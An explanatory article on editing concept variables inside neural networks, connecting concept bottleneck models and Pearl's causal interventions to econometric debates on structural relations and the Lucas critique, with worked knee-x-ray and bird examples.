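# When editing a model's internal variable fails to act like a causal intervention

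## What it means to edit a concept inside a model

A neural network computes many intermediate numbers as it turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output. Some of these numbers track things that people have words for, such as a bone spur on an x-ray, the colour of a bird's wing, or the mood of a review. Anyone with access to the network's internals can overwrite such a number while the network runs, let the rest of the computation continue, and see what happens to the output. Overwriting the number for "bone spur present" need not have the effect that a bone spur should have, but people who make such edits tend to report the results in causal language, as though they had changed the concept itself.

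### Activations and concept bottleneck models

An activation is a number, or a vector of numbers, that a network computes between its input and its output. The network computes in layers, and each layer's activations are a fixed function of the previous layer's. Ordinary training does not assign concepts to particular activations, but an activation sometimes comes to correspond to one. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) discusses a case, reported by Radford and colleagues in 2017, in which one neuron's activation in a text model reflected the sentiment of the text. When the researchers held that neuron at zero or one while the model ran, the setting affected the sentiment people saw in the output.

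In a concept bottleneck model, the designers deliberately tie internal variables to concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) showed how to apply this older idea to modern networks. A concept encoder g turns the input x into a list of predicted concept values, ĉ = g(x), with one number for each concept. A label predictor f turns that list into the final answer, ŷ = f(ĉ). The whole model is therefore f(g(x)), and the input can affect the answer only through the predicted concept values. The hats mark predictions; plain c and y are the true values, which human annotators supply for the training examples.

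One task that Koh and colleagues studied is grading osteoarthritis of the knee. The input is an x-ray and the answer is a severity grade from 0 to 3. Ten concepts lie between the two: four values for bone spurs, four for hardening of the bone and two for narrowing of the joint space, each at a different place in the knee. The true values come from radiologists' readings, covering 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients. Each value is a grade on a common scale, so bone spurs are rated by degree.

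Koh and colleagues trained such models in three ways. In an independent model, the label predictor f trains on the true concept values. In a sequential model, g trains first, and f then trains on g's predictions. In a joint model, f and g train together to minimise the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts, where λ is a weight chosen by the designer. If λ is small, the concept variables can drift away from their concepts when that makes the answer more accurate. The training method matters for editing because an edit replaces a predicted concept value with the true one, and only the independent model's f has trained on true values.

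*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes a general form for later, looser designs. A whole vector can represent each concept, and a scoring function turns the vector into a probability that the concept is present. Some models also have a side channel, a route for input information to reach the label predictor without passing through the named concepts.

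### Carrying out an edit

A concept variable is an activation, or a direction among activations, that someone takes to represent a concept people can name. Editing it means overwriting it while the model runs. Suppose a radiologist looks at a knee x-ray and sees that the encoder has scored an image artefact as a bone spur. In the encoder's list of ten concept scores, she replaces that entry, ĉⱼ, with the correct value cⱼ and leaves the other nine unchanged. The label predictor then runs again on the edited list and returns a new grade. In their experiments, Koh and colleagues used the dataset's annotations in place of a radiologist's corrections.

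For example, a toy label predictor might compute the grade as 0.5 × spur + 0.8 × narrowing. If the encoder outputs a spur value of 2 and a narrowing value of 1, the grade is 1.8. If the radiologist then sets the spur value to 0, the grade drops to 0.8.

Sometimes the person editing must also decide what number to write. Koh and colleagues built a second model that identifies bird species from 112 yes-or-no attributes. In some versions, its label predictor reads raw scores, which can take any value and are higher when an attribute is more likely to be present. No finite score means certainty, so they used the 95th percentile of the scores in the training data for a present attribute and the 5th for an absent one.

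Most networks have no explicit list of concepts to edit. In a large language model, researchers look for a direction in activation space associated with a concept and add a multiple of that direction to the activations. It is harder to change one concept alone this way. Koh and colleagues point out that even when a combination of neurons predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to edit the activations to do this.

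### Observing a value and setting it

A causal intervention sets one variable from outside and leaves every other mechanism in the system unchanged. The usual notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012), he starts from a model with one equation for each variable. The operation do(x) replaces the equation that normally determines X with the constant X = x and keeps the rest. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y in the altered model.

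P(y | c), without the "do", is the probability of y among the cases where a variable happens to have the value c. Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, uses a barometer to illustrate how this differs from P(y | do(c)). Let c be a low reading and y a storm, and suppose, using invented figures, that the air pressure is low on 20 days in 100 and the barometer always registers it. Storms follow on 15 of those 20 days and on 4 of the other 80. Someone who sees a low reading should expect a storm with probability 15/20, so P(y | c) = 0.75. Someone who forces the needle down on days picked at random learns nothing about the weather, and storms come at their usual rate of 19 in 100, so P(y | do(c)) = 0.19. Pearl shows that the two quantities agree when whatever normally determines c has no influence on y except through c. They differ here because low air pressure brings storms whether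 or not there is a barometer.

The same gap appears inside a network. In the toy label predictor, suppose that x-rays with a predicted spur value of 2 have an average predicted narrowing of 2, while those with a spur value of 0 have an average of 0.5. The average grades for the two groups are 2.6 and 0.4, a difference of 2.2. Editing the spur value from 2 to 0 on any one x-ray lowers the grade by only 1.0, because the narrowing value doesn't change. The other 1.2, more than half of the observed difference, comes from the difference in narrowing between the two groups.

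Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply Pearl's notation directly to networks in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They write do(h := h̃) for replacing the activations h at a chosen layer with new values h̃ and leaving the rest of the computation intact.

### Three claims about an edit

The claim that changing a concept changed a model's answer can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the next. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 papers on the internals of models, and judged that about half could be read as asserting more than the method had established.

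The weakest claim is that the edit changed the network's computation. This is true of every edit that writes in a new value. The same functions as before compute everything downstream from the new value, so the edit fits Pearl's definition of an intervention as long as the variable in question is the activation. The answer may not change, however. Some networks predict the concepts and the answer side by side from the same input. In these networks, as Koh and colleagues note, overwriting a predicted concept does not affect the answer, because nothing downstream uses that concept.

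A stronger claim is that the edit changed whatever functions as the concept inside the network. This can be false, because people named the variable and the name may not match what it represents. If the "bone spur" value also holds some information about the joint space, overwriting it alters both. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), an experiment can establish that an internal variable has a causal effect without resolving what the variable means. Joshi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about directions that make a language model refuse more requests. Such a direction can be used to control refusals, but it may mix several concepts, and other directions might work equally well.

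To test this claim, researchers should state beforehand what an edit must satisfy to count as an edit of the concept. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates the problem with a dialogue. Sofia is sure that A causes B and tells Omar to check by setting B to 5. If she is right, A should not respond. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A now equals 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well, and she accepts his action as the right one only when the data come out as she predicted, so no experiment could prove her wrong. A researcher who dismisses every edit with an odd effect as "not really an edit of the concept" makes the claim untestable in the same way.

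The strongest claim about an edit is that it predicts what would happen if the concept changed in the world. Koh and colleagues say they are not making this claim about their own experiments, which concern the predicted concept within the model. They illustrate the difference with knee swelling. Suppose swelling correlates closely with the grade of arthritis but does not cause it, so inducing swelling in a patient would not affect whether the patient had osteoarthritis. A model can still use swelling as a concept because it predicts the grade well. If the encoder misses the swelling in a swollen knee and the model returns too mild a grade, correcting the swelling value can bring the grade closer to the truth. But if a doctor lowers the value to find out what draining the knee would do for the arthritis, the predicted grade falls, even though draining the knee would not change the arthritis.

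The correction works because it gives the label predictor more accurate evidence about c. The predictor has learned P(y | c), which describes how grades vary with concept values. Forecasting the effect of a treatment requires P(y | do(c)), where do(c) means changing the concept in the patient.

One can also change a concept in the input image and measure how the model's output changes. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) set a concept to present in the process that generates the images, then to absent, and take the difference between the classifier's average outputs. In one test, the classifier had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and 90% of the horizontal bars were red while 90% of the vertical ones were green. With enough training data, the classifier learned to ignore colour. Changing a bar's colour then had no effect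 on the output, so the measured effect was zero, although an older correlation-based method gave colour the highest possible score.

*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) compares the two approaches. In Goyal and colleagues' approach, the concept produces the input, which then produces the answer. Koh and colleagues instead use the input to produce concept values, which then produce the answer. An edit at the bottleneck bypasses the encoder, so it cannot show whether the encoder would have detected a real change in the knee.

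### Why people edit

Whether an edit succeeds depends on its purpose. Users of concept bottleneck models usually edit a concept to correct a mistake, and the edit succeeds if the model's answer gets closer to the truth. Some corrections instead make the model's predictions worse, which Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) call "intervention harm" in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that a user may also edit a concept to give the model a hint. A radiologist who already knows that there are bone spurs can give the model that information by editing the matching concept, which would be very hard to do by altering pixels.

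Other users want to ask "what if" questions, such as whether the model would still predict severe arthritis if it had scored the joint space as normal. No true answer exists for comparison, because the case did not occur. The edit succeeds if it gives the answer the model would have reached under the supposition, which must specify what happens to the other concepts. Typical concept bottleneck models leave the other concepts unchanged. Chen and Zhao (2026) object in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* that this ignores the causal dependencies among concepts. The models in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) pass the change on to concepts that are causally downstream.

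Researchers edit a network to test an explanation of how it works. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) surveys techniques that include interchange interventions, which copy activations from a run on another input. The output has to change as the explanation predicts, and preferably in a way that rival explanations do not predict, but it need not improve. If replacing a component's activations shifts the output, that component is enough to produce the shift, but Joshi and colleagues warn that other pathways may be enough too.

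Engineers who edit a model to steer its behaviour only need the behaviour to change as intended and everything else to keep working. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) describes the second requirement as selectivity, meaning that an edit should change the targeted information without broadly corrupting unrelated state. A direction that mixes refusal with a harmless stylistic quirk might work well for an engineer but would still be poor evidence that the model has a variable for refusal.

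### Conditions on an edit

Every edit intervenes on an activation. Whether it also intervenes on the concept depends on these conditions:

- The label predictor, or whatever part of the network reads the variable, handles the new value properly.
- The variable carries the concept and nothing else.
- No other route carries the concept to the answer.
- The edit treats related concepts correctly, changing those that should change and leaving the others alone.
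- The activations stay in their natural range, meaning the set of patterns that the network produces on real inputs without any edit.
- The network uses the variable when it computes its answer.

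## Structural parameters: which relations survive a change of policy

A label predictor learns how answers correlate with concept values in its training data. An edit inserts a concept value that wasn't produced in the usual way, so the learned relation may not hold for it. Economists have worked on a similar problem since the 1930s. They fitted equations to past prices, incomes and interest rates, and governments wanted to use those equations to choose policies, but a new policy would change how prices and incomes were determined. A relation between variables is structural if it stays the same under a stated class of interventions. Much of the economists' debate was about how to recognise structural relations.

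### Autonomy

The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch called this property autonomy in a memorandum for a 1938 Cambridge conference on Jan Tinbergen's statistical work on business cycles. Trygve Haavelmo, who had worked under Frisch, developed the idea. In a 1943 article on systems of simultaneous equations, he described a small economy in which consumption depends on income, investment depends on the change in consumption, and income is the sum of the two. He then supposed that the government adjusts its spending to hold income at a chosen level. Consumption and investment no longer determine income, but Haavelmo kept the equations for both unchanged. Pearl's do(x) formalises much the same step.

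Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, illustrates autonomy with a car. Someone who tests a car on a flat, dry road can measure very accurately how its top speed depends on throttle position. The measured relation is good enough for driving at a chosen speed. But it may fail if any working part of the car changes, whereas the laws of thermodynamics and friction still hold for each part even if the others change.

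By Haavelmo's definition, a relation is more autonomous if it holds in a larger share of the structures that the economy might conceivably have. He calls a relation confluent if it comes from combining two or more others. A confluent relation depends on all of its parts, so it usually has less autonomy than each of them and never has more.

His main example concerns banks, and three equations are enough to show the point. When banks charge less than a certain "normal" rate of interest, they lend more than they take in as deposits, and when they charge more than the normal rate they lend less. Prices respond to the excess lending:

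price growth = k × excess lending

Suppose also that for some years the banks protect themselves by raising their rate whenever they have lent too much:

change in bank rate = c × excess lending

Both k and c are positive. Dividing one equation by the other gives price growth = (k/c) × change in bank rate. This confluent relation fits the data for those years perfectly, and prices rise whenever the bank rate rises. But if the authorities hold the rate above normal as a matter of policy, lending falls below deposits and prices fall, so an official who relied on the relation to raise prices would get the opposite result. The first equation still holds under the new policy, but the second fails because it described a habit of the banks that the policy has ended.

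An equation's form does not show whether it is autonomous. Haavelmo shows that another model could produce an equation with the same form as an autonomous one that would fail under the first change of interest policy. Long survival in the data does not prove autonomy either, since a relation can persist for decades only because nothing happened to break it. He calls finding autonomous relations "an art" and concludes that it takes factual knowledge and intuition.

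### What a policy question requires

Most decisions do not need a complete structural model. Jacob Marschak made this point in 1953 with the example of a firm that pays a tax on each unit it sells. In a version with invented figures, the firm is the only seller of its product, and the tax is its only cost. If it sells q units, customers pay 10 − q per unit. The tax is 2 per unit, so the profit is q × (10 − q − 2), or 8q − q², which reaches its maximum of 16 at q = 4. While the tax stays at 2, the firm can find the best quantity by trying different ones and recording the profit, without knowing anything about its customers.

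Now the tax rises for the first time, to 4. Profit becomes 6q − q², which is highest at q = 3. A firm that relies on its old records would keep q = 4 and earn 8 instead of 9. To find the better quantity in advance, it has to know how much of the old profit curve came from customers' demand and how much from the tax. If the tax had varied in the past, the firm could have fitted profit to quantity and tax together, without needing to separate the two parts. The parameters it needs therefore depend on the decision and on what has varied in its data.

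Leonid Hurwicz concluded in 1962 that, in general, a relation is structural only relative to the set of changes the analyst has in mind. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, similarly says that a causal relation is invariant to an outside variable if that variable does not enter the relation directly, even though it may change the causes within it. For example, a frost in Brazil raises the price of coffee but doesn't change how much people would buy at each price, so the demand curve is invariant to frosts. The curve is not invariant to a health scare about coffee, which changes demand directly. Heckman traces the terms "structural" and "policy invariant" to the Cowles Commission, an American research group for mathematical economics with which both Marschak and Hurwicz worked.

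Economists also disagreed about what has to stay the same. Haavelmo argued at a study week of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, recorded in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, that the link between past and future may be a parameter rather than the expected value of y for a given x. He was asked in reply what the parameter could describe if not that expected value. The two can differ. Suppose y = 2x + u, where u stands for everything else that affects y, and u has averaged −x in the past. Then y has averaged x. If a government now sets x without regard to u, and u averages zero, y averages 2x. The parameter 2 applies in both periods, but the expected value of y given x has doubled. This is again the gap between P(y | x) and P(y | do(x)).

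### The Lucas critique

By the 1970s, economists were comparing policies by simulating them in models with hundreds of fitted equations. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that such simulations could not in principle show what a new policy would do, because people change their behaviour when they learn of it.

For example, suppose that unemployment, in per cent, equals 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation), so it falls below 5 only when inflation is higher than people expected. While everyone expects inflation of 2, the data follow the line unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation, and an economist concludes that inflation of 4 would bring unemployment down to 4. The government raises inflation to 4, and unemployment at first falls to 4 as forecast. Once people expect inflation of 4, unemployment returns to 5. The data now follow the line unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation, although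 the 5 and the 0.5 in the original equation have not changed.

Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, writes the general case as

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ(λ), εₜ)

Here y is the state of the economy, x is the set of policy variables, such as tax rates, and ε is random variation. The symbol λ describes the government's rule for setting x (unrelated to the training weight λ of joint concept bottleneck models), and θ is the set of numbers that describe how people behave. Economists usually estimated θ once and kept it fixed while simulating different policies. Lucas makes θ a function of λ. In the unemployment example, λ is the average inflation that the policy produces, and the intercept of the fitted line is θ(λ) = 5 + 0.5λ.

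He argues that econometric models consist of the optimal decision rules of people and firms, and that these rules vary with the behaviour of whatever people have to forecast. Any change of policy therefore alters the model.

In Lucas's own model of inflation and output, a change of policy can move the slope, 0.5 in the example, as well as the intercept. A seller who sees the price in her own market rise cannot tell whether demand for her goods has risen or all prices are going up, so she judges by experience. If half of the unexpected variation in her price has come from her own market, she treats half of any surprise as a real improvement and supplies more accordingly. If erratic policy then triples the variance of the general price level, her own market accounts for only a quarter of the variation, and she responds half as much to the same surprise. The slope is therefore structural, in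 Hurwicz's sense, relative to changes in average inflation but not to changes in its volatility.

Another of Lucas's examples concerns consumption. Suppose people spend a fraction k of the income they regard as permanent, and their actual income is permanent income plus temporary ups and downs. A regression of spending on actual income then gives the slope

k × Var(permanent) / (Var(permanent) + Var(temporary))

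With k = 0.9 and variances of 3 and 1, the slope is 0.675. If the government announces a lasting supplement of 100, people spend 90 of it, but the regression predicts 67.5. The regression predicts well as long as incomes keep varying as they did before.

Lucas also estimated the size of the error in a prominent case. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how tax policy affects firms' purchases of equipment, assuming that firms treat every tax change as permanent. Governments that use an investment tax credit to counter recessions want firms to see it as temporary, so that firms buy equipment sooner. Using a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15% a year, Lucas calculates that a credit that is usually off for five years and on for one has about 4.5 times the effect estimated by assuming permanent changes. In the most extreme case, the factor is about 7. Lucas assumes in both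 calculations that firms adjust fully within a year, and expects a somewhat smaller factor with more realistic delays.

Lucas accepted that the models forecast well over short periods and would improve. He denied that this success was evidence for their policy simulations, because a forecast for next quarter can be accurate when θ drifts slowly and an economist keeps re-estimating it. He also noted that the founders of econometrics, Marschak in particular, had anticipated most of his criticism.

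### How much invariance is enough

Applied strictly, the critique rules out nearly every relation that anyone could fit to data, including those that Lucas preferred. According to Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showed that the method of Lucas and his colleague Thomas Sargent is vulnerable to the same logic. People who forecast rationally should allow for a change of rule before it comes, and an economist who treats a new λ as a complete surprise leaves this out. Lucas's tax example already contains the effect. Firms that know a credit may arrive later face a higher cost of holding equipment now, because the credit would cut the value of what they own.

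Christopher Sims objected to structural models for a different reason. To separate a demand curve from a supply curve, a modeller has to assume that some variable, such as the weather, affects only one of them. Large models needed many such assumptions, and Heckman reports that Sims found them "incredible". Sims proposed vector autoregressions instead, which forecast each variable from the past values of all the variables and assume much less. He later added that governments seldom change their policy rules permanently. Most decisions follow a pattern that people already know, so relations estimated from past data may still predict their effects well enough.

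Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard proposed a way to test for invariance in 1983. It concerns the relation of y given x, such as unemployment given inflation. The variable x is weakly exogenous if analysts can estimate the parameters they want from that relation alone, without modelling how x comes about. It is super-exogenous if those parameters also stay the same when the process behind x changes. To test for this, a researcher finds a date when the behaviour of x changed and checks whether the relation of y given x changed too. In the unemployment example, average inflation moves from 2 to 4 and the intercept moves from 6 to 7, so inflation is not super-exogenous for that line.

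Such a test requires that a change occurred within the sample, and passing it shows invariance only to changes like that one. The test can also miss failures of invariance. In 2001, Jesper Lindé ran the tests on data from simulated economies in which Lucas's critique applied by construction. In samples of realistic size, they often failed to detect it.

Eric Leeper and Tao Zha (2003) considered an intervention small enough to be safe, or "modest", if it does not lead people to revise their view of the policy rule. They judged this by comparing the intervention's effect with the effects of the policy surprises people were used to. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (Wang, 2026) uses a similar standard for interventions that work through a series of surprises. The method is most credible for short periods and moderate changes, because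 a series of large, persistent surprises in one direction would suggest to people that the rule itself had changed.

Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf (2023) weaken the requirement in a different way. According to Wang, their approach assumes that private behaviour depends on policy only through the path that people expect for the policy instrument. Someone who knows how the economy responds to surprises about present and future interest rates can then combine these responses to reproduce the effects of another policy rule, without specifying people's preferences or firms' technology. The method needs data on several kinds of policy surprise that researchers can tell apart. It still assumes invariance, but of the whole block of private behaviour rather than of individual preferences and technologies.

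Building models from individual choices, which many economists saw as the answer to Lucas, has a mixed record. Heckman wrote in 1999 that economic data had yielded few stable structural parameters. Chatelain and Ralf (2020), in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, argue that Lucas overstated his case and that neither models of individual choice nor Sims's autoregressions solved the problem Lucas raised. They also argue that useful work was held back for about two decades by the belief that Lucas had shown stabilisation policy could not be evaluated.

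### Predictions for policies outside the data

In a large experiment in rural Mexico, the Progresa programme paid poor families to keep their children in school. Of 506 villages, 320 were chosen at random to receive the payments first. The payments came to about a quarter of household income. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin had built a structural model of parents' choices about school, children's work and further births. *Evaluating Conditional Cash Transfer Policies with Machine Learning Methods* (Chen, 2018) compares that model directly with five machine learning methods. Chen trained the five methods on 12,595 records from families who had not yet received any money, then used them to predict school attendance in the villages that received the payments in 1998.

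Across eight groups of children, the structural model missed the actual attendance rate by 2.76 percentage points on average. The machine learning methods missed by between 2.15 and 2.54 points. The worst single error was 8.4 points for the structural model and 6.7 for the others. Chen concludes that Lucas's problem did very mild harm, if any, in this case.

The experiment is weaker evidence about invariance than the ranking suggests, because a model can have a small average error even when it has the effect of the policy wrong. Two of the five methods, the decision trees CART and C4.5, did not capture the effect of the transfer at all, so they would have predicted the same attendance with or without it. Both still had a smaller average error than the structural model. For girls aged 12 to 15 who were behind in school, CART predicted 73.4% attendance. Attendance in Chen's data was 70.7% in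 the villages with the transfer and 57.3% in those without it, so CART's prediction was close for some reason other than a correct account of the transfer. For comparison, using the rates from the villages without the transfer as the forecast for all eight groups would have given an average error of about 5.3 points.

The ranking of the methods reversed when Chen simulated families from marriage onwards, predicting their income, births and school failures. The structural model stayed within about 10 points of the actual attendance rates, while some machine learning methods were off by as much as 30. Errors in the predicted incomes and births accumulated over the simulated years, so this was not a test of a new policy. The result does show that the assumptions in a structural model can make up for missing data.

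Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, ran a cleaner test on simulated economies, where the correct answer is known. These were standard macroeconomic models in which households and firms plan ahead. Neural networks trained on data from one policy rule predicted the economy's next state well under that rule but could do badly under another. Training the same networks on the same amount of data, drawn from a wider range of states and rules, reduced the error under new rules by a factor of 10 to 280. Gains of this size appeared only where the new rule took the economy into states that the first training set did not cover. Where the new rule kept the economy within a narrower range than the original rule had, the original error was already small.

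In Xu's explanation of part of the failure, the next state depends on the present state and the government's action, and the action depends on the state through a rule. A network that has learned the first relation separately can predict under a new rule by substituting the new actions, but one that has learned only the two relations combined, which in Haavelmo's terms is a confluent relation, has fitted the old rule into its weights. Xu adds that learning the first relation separately is not enough for variables that depend on expectations, because people's behaviour then changes with the rule and the economic model has to be solved again.

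### From a change of policy to an edit

Lucas and his predecessors wrote about economies, and the comparison with an edit holds only in part. The edit corresponds to the policy change, and the label predictor to the fitted equations. Lucas's first premise carries over fairly well, because training adjusts the label predictor's weights to reduce its errors, which brings the predictor close to the best rule for the joint distribution of concept values and answers in the training data. The second premise carries over too, because a different joint distribution would have led to different weights.

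Lucas could assume that people learn of a new situation and adjust to it. That step fails for a frozen network, because nothing in it re-optimises when someone overwrites an activation. The edit leaves the weights unchanged, so θ does not depend on λ. Later layers can offset the effect of an edit, but only by applying the same fixed function to a new input. Unlike an economist studying a country, a researcher can run the network after an edit to see what it outputs.

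The relation between the concept values in the list and the network's answer is therefore fully autonomous with respect to edits. The older worry applies instead to the relation between concept values and the correct answer, which the label predictor learned from examples. Haavelmo showed how such learning goes wrong in a study of demand. If prices, incomes and the cost of living happen to move together over time, an equation with the wrong coefficients can fit the data at least as well as the true demand curve, but it stops fitting when they no longer move together.

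The same can happen in a model that grades knees. Suppose the correct grade equals the spur value, hardening of the bone plays no part, and the spur and hardening values are equal in every training example. A label predictor that computes 0.5 × spur + 0.5 × hardening then makes no errors in training. Now suppose a patient has hardening of 2 and no spurs. The encoder, trained only on cases where the two match, scores both as 2. A radiologist corrects the spur value to 0. The correct grade is 0, but the model returns 1. The weights have not changed since training, but they give correct grades only when the two values are equal, and the edit made them unequal.

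Measuring accuracy on new x-rays from the same hospital would not have revealed the fault, because those x-rays come from the same distribution, where the fault does not show. Lucas made the same point about forecasts. A version of the super-exogeneity test might reveal it. Researchers could look for a second hospital where spurs and hardening occur separately, and check whether the grades there follow the same function of the concept values. As in economics, a relation that passes this test may still fail under other kinds of change.

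How autonomous the label predictor must be depends on the purpose of the edit, just as the knowledge Marschak's firm needed depended on the tax rate. When a radiologist corrects every wrong value, the resulting list describes a real knee, and the learned P(y | c) is adequate if the training data included enough knees like it. Correcting only some of the values leaves a mixture of true and predicted ones. If the label predictor was trained only on predicted values, its weights partly fit the encoder's usual errors, as the slope in the consumption regression partly fit temporary income. A "what if" edit can set a combination of values that no patient in the data had. Forecasting a treatment requires the most autonomy, as the example of knee swelling showed.

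Leeper and Zha's idea of modesty applies only loosely to model edits. A small edit is often safer than a large one because the label predictor may have had no training examples near the values a large edit produces. People's beliefs, which matter in Leeper and Zha's setting, play no part here.

Adaptation returns when developers retrain the network on edited examples. The weights then depend on how the developers chose the edits, so Lucas's θ(λ) applies again, with θ as the weights and λ as the editing procedure. In the knee example, suppose the developers overwrite the spur value with random numbers during training and keep the original grade as the target. The hardening value still predicts the grade perfectly, so the best rule gives hardening a weight of 1 and spurs a weight of 0. If a radiologist later corrects the spur value, the grade does not change. Suppose instead that the developers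 add knees whose two values differ to the training set, with the correct spur values written in. The best rule now puts all its weight on spurs, and the same correction gives the right grade. Lucas's firms and households anticipate changes, whereas the network's weights change only when someone trains it. But a test that uses one kind of edit on a network trained with another has the same weakness as a simulation that keeps θ fixed while λ changes.

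## How far correcting a concept corrects the answer

Researchers usually test edits in a concept bottleneck model on cases with known answers. They replace some of the predicted concept values with correct ones and check whether the final answer improves. Intervention accuracy is how often the final answer is right after a given number of these replacements.

Researchers repeat the test with no corrections, then one, then two and so on, and plot accuracy against the number of corrections. The curve starts at the model's ordinary accuracy and ends at the accuracy that the label predictor f reaches when given only true concept values. For answers on a scale, such as arthritis grades, they plot the average error instead, so the curve falls if the corrections help.

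A rising accuracy curve shows that replacing the model's values with true ones brings its answers closer to the truth on average, for cases like those in the test set and for the order in which the researchers made the corrections. This is direct evidence that users can correct the model, but much weaker evidence about "what if" edits. The previous section described a faulty label predictor that computes 0.5 × spur + 0.5 × hardening, although only spurs determine the correct grade. That predictor has a perfect curve on patients whose two values always match. If both values are 1 for a knee and the encoder scores both as 2, the model returns a grade of 2. Correcting the spur value brings the grade to 1.5, and correcting the hardening value as well brings it to 1, which is right. But someone who then sets hardening to 0 to see what difference it makes gets a grade of 0.5, when the correct grade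 is still 1.

The average can also hide single cases in which a correction turned a right answer into a wrong one.

### The three training schemes

The shape of the curve depends on what the label predictor received during training. Koh and colleagues trained their independent, sequential and joint models by minimising the losses below. L_Y is the loss on the answer, L_C is the loss on one concept, i indexes training examples and j indexes concepts.

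- Independent: f minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ), and g separately minimises Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ).
- Sequential: g trains as in the independent scheme, and f then minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ).
- Joint: f and g together minimise Σᵢ [L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)].

The joint model approaches a standard network that ignores the concepts as λ approaches zero, and the sequential model as λ grows very large. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for knees and λ = 0.01 for birds because those values gave the best answers while keeping the concepts accurate.

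Without any corrections, the models made the following errors. The knee column gives the root mean square error on the scale from 0 to 3, and the bird columns give the percentage of photographs assigned to the wrong one of 200 species.

| Model | Knee grade | Birds | Birds, changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
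| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |

For the last column, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training images, each species had its own kind of background, so all robins might appear against the sky. The researchers shuffled these pairings in the test images. The standard network had learned to use the background and did worst. The bottleneck models relied on it less because many species share an attribute such as a black wing, so the attribute appeared against many backgrounds. The bottleneck models still got about half of the birds wrong, and their concept errors rose from about 3% to 7%. This test doesn't involve editing concepts, but it is relevant to autonomy because the relation between attributes and species stayed the same when the relation between background and species changed. Koh and colleagues do not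 expect the same benefit from an arbitrary set of concepts.

### Corrections on knees and birds

To fix the order of correction for the knees in advance, Koh and colleagues corrected each of the ten concepts alone on a separate set of patients and ranked the concepts by how much the predicted grade improved. On the test patients, correcting the top two cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model started with slightly higher error than the others but had the lowest error once all ten values were correct.

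This curve probably overstates how much correcting concepts helps. Radiologists recorded spurs and hardening only for participants who had reached a grade that counts as osteoarthritis in at least one knee at some visit, and the researchers entered zeros for everyone else. Some of the "true" zeros therefore follow from the grade, so correcting a value to one of them gives the model information about the answer.

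Koh and colleagues also trained a joint model on the knee data with λ = 0.01, which put little weight on predicting the concepts correctly. Giving this model the true concept values slightly increased its error. Its concept variables had drifted from the concepts they were meant to represent, so the correct spur value was the wrong value to insert. In another variant, they replaced the three-layer label predictor with a single linear layer. Accuracy before corrections was similar, but corrections helped less, and they could not explain why.

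Bird predictions were harder to correct. Many of the 112 attributes describe the same property, such as wing colour, so Koh and colleagues corrected all the attributes for a property together. They chose the properties at random and had to correct several to produce a large gain. The independent model again responded best. The sequential and joint models read raw scores, which the researchers had to set to the 5th or 95th percentile, and they suspected that this workaround explained part of the difference. To check, they trained a joint model whose label predictor reads probabilities, which a correction can set directly to 0 or 1. This model responded better to corrections, but its error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

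### Why true values can mislead a label predictor

Koh and colleagues attribute most of these results to a mismatch in distribution. In the sequential and joint schemes, f is trained on predicted values, but a correction supplies true ones.

Suppose the correct grade equals the spur value, and the encoder always predicts half of it. A sequential label predictor learns to double its input, while an independent one, trained only on true values, learns to return its input unchanged. For a knee with a true spur value of 1, the encoder outputs 0.5. Before any correction, the sequential model returns the correct grade of 1 and the independent model returns 0.5. After a radiologist enters the true value, the sequential model returns 2 and the independent model returns 1. Random errors can also cause problems, because the best rule for predicted values gives little weight to a concept the encoder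 often misjudges, and correcting that concept then changes the answer too little.

Independent training moves the mismatch to the other end of the curve. The label predictor receives unfamiliar inputs before any concept is corrected and familiar inputs only after all of them are. In between, its inputs mix corrected and uncorrected concepts.

The mismatch can be strong enough that correcting concepts makes the answers worse. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, ran the same kind of test on SkinCon, a set of skin images that medical experts annotated with concepts. Under sequential and joint training, corrections raised the error regardless of the order in which the researchers corrected the concepts. They suspect that the list of concepts was too short and that the predicted values had carried extra information about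 the answer, which was lost when corrections replaced those values with 0 or 1. A later section covers this leakage.

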